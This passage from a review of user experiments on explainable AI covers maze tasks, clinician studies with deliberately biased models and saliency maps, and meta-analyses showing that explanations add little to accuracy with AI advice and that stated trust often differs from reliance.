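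In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw the line. The line made no measurable difference on the small and medium mazes. On the largest ones, it reduced over-reliance and people chose the right exit more often. Bansal and colleagues had looked for this combination without finding it, although this experiment compared the line with the AI's answer alone, not with a confidence score.

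The researchers then gave 170 new participants the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", which takes much longer to follow than a drawn line. On medium and large mazes, people who read the written path accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and did no better than people without an explanation. So correct information isn't enough to help people catch wrong answers if they have to work to use it.

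In a third, exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even easier to see. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong answer. Each saw about three wrong answers, so this result is based on roughly 45 decisions.

How much effort people are willing to make also depends on what they stand to gain. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. The drawn line helped here too. In the last experiment, 76 people put a money value on the AI's help, and valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

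This is convincing evidence about mazes, and it fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but it is weaker evidence about explanations of real models. No model produced these lines, and the researchers ensured that every wrong answer included a visible mistake. A highlighted word in a film review doesn't reveal a mistake as plainly as a line that crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that few people will solve mazes with an AI outside a laboratory, but they compare the drawn path to a chess program that shows the moves it predicts will follow its suggestion. The closest everyday cases are probably tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

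### Why stated trust and behaviour differ

People's ratings of a model do not reliably predict how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, participants were more confident in the readable two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed both equally closely. When the team repeated the experiment, it found no measurable difference in confidence. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70 per cent of people who judged beer reviews found the AI helpful when it came with hand-picked highlights for one or both answers, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence. People who saw the highlights were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

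In the tweet experiment, the two measures of trust moved in opposite directions. Faithful highlights lowered stated trust in the 97 per cent accurate model from 3.0 to 2.7. But people who saw them changed a correct label to match the model's wrong one in 36 per cent of the cases where they could have, compared with 6 per cent for people who saw no highlights. These percentages rest on few decisions, because each group had about 32 people and the model made so few errors that each person had about one chance to copy one. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural measure as ambiguous and in need of validation.

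One reason for the gap is that questionnaires measure people's opinions of the model, while their behaviour also depends on effort and reward. In the maze experiment with two rates of pay, the same people used the same AI with the same explanations, but accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. Asking them how much they trusted the AI would not have predicted that change.

Buçinca and colleagues point out that someone who has to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, whereas someone judging the fat content of a meal with the AI's help can ignore it. People try to save mental effort, so what they notice and like in one task may not matter in the other. When the team asked participants to think aloud while making real decisions, they seemed to think harder than they otherwise would, so think-aloud studies can also give a misleading picture.

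Designers can force people to pay attention, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but also made people less willing to accept correct advice. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so their ratings were a poor guide to which system worked best.

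Behaviour also depends on how much people trust themselves. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people in the United States and Britain to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The participants practised on five mushrooms, with a chart of the features that most influenced an AI's predictions. Some could also change a mushroom's features and watch the AI's prediction change. They all then judged 20 more mushrooms without seeing charts or predictions. For each, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to the AI. They earned 15 points for a correct decision and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one.

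Nearly nine in ten participants said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms, yet they made 65 per cent of the decisions themselves. They were wrong in 44.8 per cent of those, while the AI was wrong in about 20 per cent of the decisions delegated to it. At these error rates, under the higher penalty, participants would lose about 3 points on average for each decision they made themselves and gain about 7 for each one they delegated. Under the lower penalty, they would gain about 4 and 10 points respectively. Neither the size of the penalty nor the interactive chart measurably changed how often people delegated.

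By the end, participants reported more trust in the AI than before, although most had rarely used it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust differs from willingness to delegate. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because someone can think fairly well of an AI and still prefer their own judgement, especially after only five practice cases. The two measures also have no common unit, since a given level of reported trust doesn't correspond to any particular share of delegated decisions. Everyone saw explanations during practice, so the experiment can't show whether explanations widened or narrowed the gap.

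Questionnaires about understanding have a similar weakness. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding.

### Explanations from language models

Most of the models in these experiments were simple by current standards. They sorted reviews or tweets into two classes or added up a price, and the maze and diet app experiments used no working model. The explanations were weights, highlighted words, rules or lines. Language models instead write fluent arguments, which Maes and co-authors (2025) warn can justify false information and discredit true information.

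The law-school questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues come closest to this. No software of the time could explain the answers well, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, taking arguments for the right answers from a preparation book and inventing equally polished ones for the wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants who read the argument for its answer did worse than those who saw only its confidence.

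*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a 2025 experiment in which explanations had the same drawback, but cited sources reduced over-reliance. Based on the maze experiments, we would expect this if opening a source is quicker than finding the answer independently. A source that is long or only loosely supports the answer should help much less.

It is less clear whether visible reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before or alongside an answer, reduces over-reliance. If each step is quick to check, it should work like the line through the maze. If the reader has to reconstruct the whole problem to follow it, it is more like the written list of turns, which did not reduce over-reliance. The small study by Zhu and colleagues fits the second possibility, since students judged mathematics answers no better with the model's justification than without it. However,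 the stakes were low, and a reader who knows the subject well may find errors in the steps that these students missed.

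## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors can check a model's explanation against their medical knowledge, so explanations might help professionals more than they helped lay participants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether explanations would help clinicians catch a badly flawed model.

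### A biased model and its saliency maps

The team showed patient descriptions (vignettes) to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Every patient had acute respiratory failure. Participants read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

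Participants diagnosed the first two patients without AI and the next six with an AI model's ratings. Three of the six ratings came from a standard model and three from models trained to be biased, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps over the X-rays. The biased models' maps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these maps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

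Without AI, participants got 73.0 per cent of diagnoses right. Adding the measured changes to this baseline gives their accuracy with each kind of advice:

| Advice | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy was about two points higher when they also saw the maps, but this could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants less accurate than with no AI. Most of the drop in accuracy came from participants diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

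The maps showed the fault, but participants did not act on it. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the map and what it shows about the model. A reader can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is estimating age, and a clinician might dismiss the patch as noise. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment found written rules easier to understand, and about nine in ten rejected a model whose rules mentioned race and gender. They were also judging the model itself, while Jabbour's participants were diagnosing a patient. Jabbour's team cautions that its participants were younger than average and that other clinicians might have understood the maps better.

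### Wrong advice on antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, 89 per cent of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation, which was right eight times and wrong four times. The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of using a real model. Five experts rated 24 drugs for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the score for each choice was the chosen drug's rating.

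Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with an empty one, a note that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes. The real explanations either listed four facts from the patient's history or gave experts' prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own. With recommendations, their average scores were:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
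|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across all 12 recommendations, clinicians averaged 0.356, the same as without AI, although they would have scored 0.667 by always following the advice. Wrong recommendations lowered their scores, and right ones didn't measurably raise them. Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of facts, the only combination that left them measurably below their unaided average. But they scored 0.298 when wrong advice came with no explanation, and the difference is too small to establish that the list itself did harm. Clinicians' average confidence in their choices stayed between 3.57 and 3.70 out of 5 in every condition.

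### Confidence, trust and accuracy

Explanations in a profession's own terms might be easier to use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that lists the features dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole, and outlines where it found them. They asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well.

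Clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2 per cent to 72.3 per cent with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2 per cent when they also saw the AI's explanation, but this further gain could be due to chance.

Confidence and trust rose much more clearly. When clinicians saw explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses increased by 12 per cent and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18 per cent. At this stage the system also displayed how certain it was, but clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its certain ones. They agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 67.9 per cent of the time with explanations and 63.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

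A follow-up experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used a more accurate model and displayed only the explanation the model was most confident in. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with the explanation added. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and didn't change for 22. However, each dermatologist diagnosed a set of 16 images twice, always with the explanations the second time, so seeing the images again may account for some of the gain. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

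Other specialists also got most of their benefit from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

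Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetrician in training to estimate from ultrasound images how far a pregnancy had advanced. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate. It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw the parts of earlier images on which the AI had based its estimate, but this further drop was not significant. Their confidence rose slightly, but their trust in the AI did not.

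Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved, so opinions tracked benefit better in this small group than in the lay experiments. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who would improve.

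Wider research on clinicians' trust is just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three reported no effect, and two reported that the effect depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. The reported samples ranged from two physicians to 295, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one of the studies, on chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made the 41 practitioners more willing to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

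Higher trust is most worrying when the AI is wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed six radiologists 36 lung nodules with an AI's rating of how likely each was to be malignant. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the rating. For another third, they also saw scores for visual attributes, such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw the rating, the scores and typical examples of each attribute. When the AI was wrong, more explanation tended to make the radiologists more confident in it. With both scores and examples, they made better diagnoses when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

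Six radiologists are too few for a precise estimate, and they worked from single two-dimensional slices, which they found unfamiliar. The researchers also chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it had been 93 per cent accurate in earlier tests. This error rate affects the result if explanations help doctors when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong. For example, if an explanation added 5 percentage points to a doctor's accuracy when the AI was right and subtracted 10 when it was wrong, it would lower overall accuracy by 2.5 points in a test where half the advice was wrong, but raise it by about 4 points with an AI that was right 93 per cent of the time.

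### When experts can check the answer

The clearest benefit for experts comes from a factory experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked one shift of workers at a Siemens electronics plant to find defects in images of products. The task copied the workers' real job, and they had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw saliency maps that marked where a defect might be.

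Workers with maps achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 for those without maps and 95.6 for the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's correct judgements (98.6 per cent against 93.5), overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9 against 86.4) and worked just as fast. Advocates of explanations hope for results like these. Both groups saw the AI's score, which makes the comparison stronger than if they had seen only its verdict.

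The team repeated the design with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1 per cent without maps to 83.8 per cent with them, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions with maps (50.8 per cent) than without (57.7 per cent). Their accuracy improved because they accepted correct predictions more often, mainly when the X-ray had no lesion.

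Fok and Weld's argument about verification probably explains the contrast. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with a faultless product to see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist has no such reference and must still interpret the highlighted shadow.

Reading an explanation can even replace checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype for planning hospital shifts. Participants welcomed explanations of the AI's advice but did not accept more of it or feel more confident. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge.

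*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that after physicians saw a language model's advice, their beneficial changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one. Both kinds of change were more common when the model gave a supporting citation, which should make its advice easier to check. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time with a citation and 34 per cent without one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35 per cent of the time with a citation and 92 per cent without one.

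This contrasts with the 2025 experiment in which cited sources reduced over-reliance. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more likely to see support for it. The figures therefore don't show how much of the difference the citations caused.

### Experience within a profession

More experienced professionals do not consistently gain more from explanations. Rosenbacke describes an experiment in which marked-up X-rays made 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but did not measurably help 106 radiologists. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians also benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. In the first melanoma experiment, however, clinicians with the most experience of examining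 magnified images of skin gained the most. The second melanoma experiment found no relation between gains and years in dermatology.

Part of the answer may be that novices have more to gain from right advice, while experts are better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, some of which used explanations written by a language model. Lay participants deferred more to the AI when they saw explanations. Experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice, though Jabbour's results show that such resistance has limits.

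Knowing about AI did not help the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment. Those who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with it made worse choices, but they were more confident and rated the recommendations as more helpful.

### What vignettes leave out

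A vignette lets researchers give every clinician the same patient and control when the AI is wrong, but it leaves out much of what shapes decisions at work, such as time pressure. The radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' study had no time limit, unlike doctors on a busy ward. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

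Most of these experiments also end before habits can form. After months with one system, clinicians might learn where it fails, or they might stop reading its explanations. Rosenbacke describes physicians and pharmacists who skipped explanations that seemed redundant or complex, or that delayed a decision. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the output of a different model so that participants could not learn which advice to trust.

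Learning also requires feedback. The lay participants who judged beer and book reviews found out after each one whether they were right, but a doctor may not find out whether a diagnosis was correct for weeks, if ever. Tests can also leave out the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice, so over-reliance could not lower their scores.

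Clinicians are also not held accountable for mistakes about invented patients. Accountability might make them more careful, or they might treat an explanation as a justification they can point to later. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online price-estimation experiment with 200 people. Explanations shifted perceived responsibility towards the AI, and this shift was associated with following more wrong advice. Clinicians who are legally responsible for a patient may respond differently.

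Daily use of a system doesn't by itself fill these gaps. Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital has used an AI that recommends insulin doses and explains them, but *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested the explanations with eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients.

### An experiment in live use

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran an experiment on real decisions at a fashion company. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received advice from a readable model, a weighted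 average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received advice from an opaque model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

Employees accepted the readable model's advice less often and made worse decisions with it, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. In interviews, they described working out why the model must be wrong and then overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the employees believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. People pricing apartments had made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to a readable model's inflated price.

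The researchers say that the two models performed at a similar level, but the models differed in more than readability. They used different data, and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque one, which may have made them more willing to accept its advice.

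## Pooled results of the trust and decision experiments

Explanations helped factory workers find defects, made no measurable difference to people judging beer reviews, and seem to have made some radiologists less accurate when the AI was wrong. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since many of the experiments had small groups. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average, giving the most weight to the most precise results, so that chance errors partly cancel out.

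Experiments score people on different scales, so the analyst first converts each result into a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points and explanations raise average accuracy from 75 to 76 per cent, the standardised mean difference is 0.1. The meta-analyses described here use Hedges' g, a version of this measure with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

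Results can also differ because explanations really help more in some experiments than in others. Statisticians call this heterogeneity. A common measure of it, I², is the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error.

### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles in which people classified cases and researchers marked each decision right or wrong. People who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than people who saw the advice alone, but only by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). They outperformed people with no AI support by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Most of this second gain probably comes from the advice itself, as it did in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

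The standardised mean difference, d, can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The chance is about 52.5 per cent for d = 0.09, barely above the 50 per cent expected if the groups did not differ, and about 64 per cent for d = 0.52. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the two gains in accuracy are 0.9 and 5.2 points.

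Most single experiments are far too small to find an effect of 0.09, because an experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group, by the usual calculation, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An experiment with about 100 people per group, such as Bansal and colleagues' study, can reliably detect only differences of 0.4 or more. Many of the experiments that found no measurable benefit are therefore compatible with a slight one. Small experiments that did find a benefit are likely to have overestimated it, because only a large difference would have stood out from the noise.

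The 0.09 is an average over 68 comparisons that did not all have the same true effect. If they had, Q, a standard measure of spread, would have been about 67. It was 133.5, so chance accounts for only about half the variation (I² = 50 per cent). When Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² fell to 15 per cent and the average was 0.10. Removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, but the average hardly changed, so it does not depend much on those five results. The confidence interval is for the average, not the range of individual effects, so explanations in a particular system could help much more than 0.16 or do harm.

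Adding experiments has narrowed the interval around this estimate without changing the average. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and also found an average of 0.09, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. An even earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag cites, found a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant. The three pools overlap, so they don't confirm one another independently.

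### Risk of bias

Pooling many experiments reduces chance error but doesn't remove errors that skew many of them in the same direction. Haag therefore graded the 33 studies in the 27 articles with a checklist from medical research. The checklist covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned procedure, whether results are missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

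Many articles did not explain how they had assigned participants to groups, and some researchers excluded people after assigning them. Such exclusions can make an effect appear where there is none. For example, if a researcher drops participants who rushed past the explanations, only the group that was shown explanations loses its careless members.

The estimated benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall average to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Unlike the original interval, this one includes zero, but the two averages are too close to conclude that the effect disappeared. An effect of 0.05 or 0.07 is tiny, since it means a person with explanations would outperform one without them between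 51 and 52 per cent of the time.

Even the low-risk figure may be too high. Few researchers in this field publish an analysis plan in advance, so Haag still rated a study low-risk if its only problem was a missing plan. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one.

However, the high-risk figure comes from only four studies, and the pattern did not recur in the comparison with no AI support. In that comparison, the benefit was larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), though this difference could be due to chance. A test for publication bias, which checks whether less precise studies report systematically larger effects, found no sign of it in either comparison.

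### Kinds of explanation

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. Relative to plain AI advice, feature attribution improved performance by 0.11 and similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactual explanations reduced it by a negligible 0.02. The differences between the three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and Haag concludes that the kind of explanation does not systematically affect performance.

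The data don't support a claim that strong. The interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do noticeable harm or bring noticeable benefit. Haag's 2024 version estimated 0.17 for counterfactual explanations, 0.18 for examples and 0.06 for feature attribution, and the ranking changed completely as studies were added. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a method.

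Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well its form fits the task. The maze experiments support this, since a drawn path helped people but the same path described in words did not. Fok and Weld would sort explanations by whether they let people verify the answer, but the meta-analysis did not test that distinction. Its average may combine a few explanations that make checking easy with many that don't.

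The baseline also varied. In some experiments the control group saw only the AI's answer, and in others it saw the AI's confidence as well. Bansal and colleagues found confidence hard to improve on, so explanations were probably tested against a harder baseline when the control group saw it.

### When people and AI work together

Helping people do better than they do with plain AI advice is a modest goal if the AI would do better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone (0.07 to 0.39). The first figure may be too high, because researchers seem to have published experiments more often when AI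 helped people.

Experiments with explanations did not have significantly better results than experiments without them, and neither did experiments that displayed the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. But their analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have had harder tasks or weaker models. Haag's comparison is a better test of explanations because each experiment had its own control group without them. The small average effect it found somewhat supports the same advice, at least for classification tasks like those already studied.

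Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

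The results behind these averages vary even more than Haag's. For the comparison with the better partner, I² was 97.7 per cent, so almost none of the variation between results was sampling error. The type of task accounted for some of the variation. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose from fixed options, and somewhat better, though not significantly so, when they created something such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the experiments ended in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people work with current language models.

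### Feedback and learning

The results may be poor partly because participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback.

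When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they got both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The difference between the two situations was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help people mainly when feedback lets them learn how much to rely on the AI.

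This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The favourable result comes from 24 of the 370 comparisons, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, though the result kept the same direction when the team controlled for other recorded features one at a time.

A good result with explanations does not prove that the explanations caused it, since people judging beer reviews did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence. To separate the effects of explanations and feedback, researchers would need to compare four groups, given explanations, feedback on their answers, both or neither. Even then, the result might not apply to doctors, who often wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

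### Trust and calibration

The evidence on trust is harder to pool into a useful number. Across studies, explainability and trust have a moderate positive correlation, but this doesn't show whether adding explanations raises trust. A system with good explanations may also be more accurate or have a better interface, and either could raise trust. If the same people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, liking the system in general will raise both ratings. Only experiments that add explanations and change nothing else can isolate the effect of explanations. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment, adding explanations did not raise trust.

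Some reviews count favourable studies instead of averaging their effect sizes. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of 33 assessments reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence, and 23 of 34 reported better decisions. These results seem far more encouraging than a difference of 0.09, but a count gives a slight improvement the same weight as a large one, and a study of six doctors the same weight as a study of several hundred. Counting can also mean attributing the benefit of the AI's advice to its explanations. For example, the review cites the experiment with neurosurgeons as a success, although nearly all of their improvement came from the AI's prediction.

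Higher trust is beneficial only if it matches the AI's competence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 11 of 57 studies reported such a match, and three of those also reported problems such as over-reliance.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether people catch the AI's mistakes, because it can rise while they catch fewer of them, as happened with the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study. The same could be true of the small average gain that Haag reported.

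Pooling can therefore show fairly firmly that explanations add little to the average accuracy people reach with AI advice on classification tasks. It provides weaker evidence about professional use, because Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, and several of the experiments with doctors had that design. Haag also excluded studies that showed explanations only after a task to help people with the next one, so the average doesn't measure what people might learn from explanations over months.

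These pooled results do not cover debugging. Participants earned credit only for classifying cases correctly, not for noticing that a model relied on a shortcut.

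## Experiments in which people search for planted faults

To test whether explanations help people debug, researchers can build a model with a known fault, show people its predictions and explanations, and see whether they find the fault. A good experiment also includes a sound model for comparison and a group of people who see no explanations. Without the sound model, someone who distrusts every model would seem to have found the fault.

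### Snow behind the wolves

In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of how the animal looked.

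Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier that labelled images as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students said they trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

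The change is large, but nearly half of the students had already suggested snow, among other cues, before they saw any explanation. Snow is easy to see and name, it is obviously not part of the animal, and it could explain both of the classifier's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make people more certain of a reasonable guess, but not that they can reveal a cue few people would think of. Seeing the same photographs a second time may also have helped some students. Because the students never saw a classifier without the fault, we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered their trust in that too.

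*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky and wolf test with better controls. The researchers recruited 1,150 online workers for three tasks and assigned each person to one condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. While studying, some saw no explanations, others saw maps from one of six attribution methods, and another group saw maps of visually striking regions computed without the model.

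On the husky and wolf task, people without explanations correctly predicted an average of 61.6 per cent of the model's answers. The average was 82.5 per cent for people who had studied maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, and 58.6 per cent for those who had studied the uninformative maps. The model was wrong about half of the animals shown, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal. Three of the six methods gave a statistically significant improvement. Attribution maps can therefore help people learn that a model uses the background, and the benefit comes from more than having something extra to look at.

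The benefit depended on the task. When the model sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, the best maps raised people's average from 75.2 to 85.0 per cent. When it had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused, no method helped and people stayed near 60 per cent. Colin and colleagues' explanation resembles Rudin's point that a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Their data fit this explanation, since maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, but they tested only three tasks.

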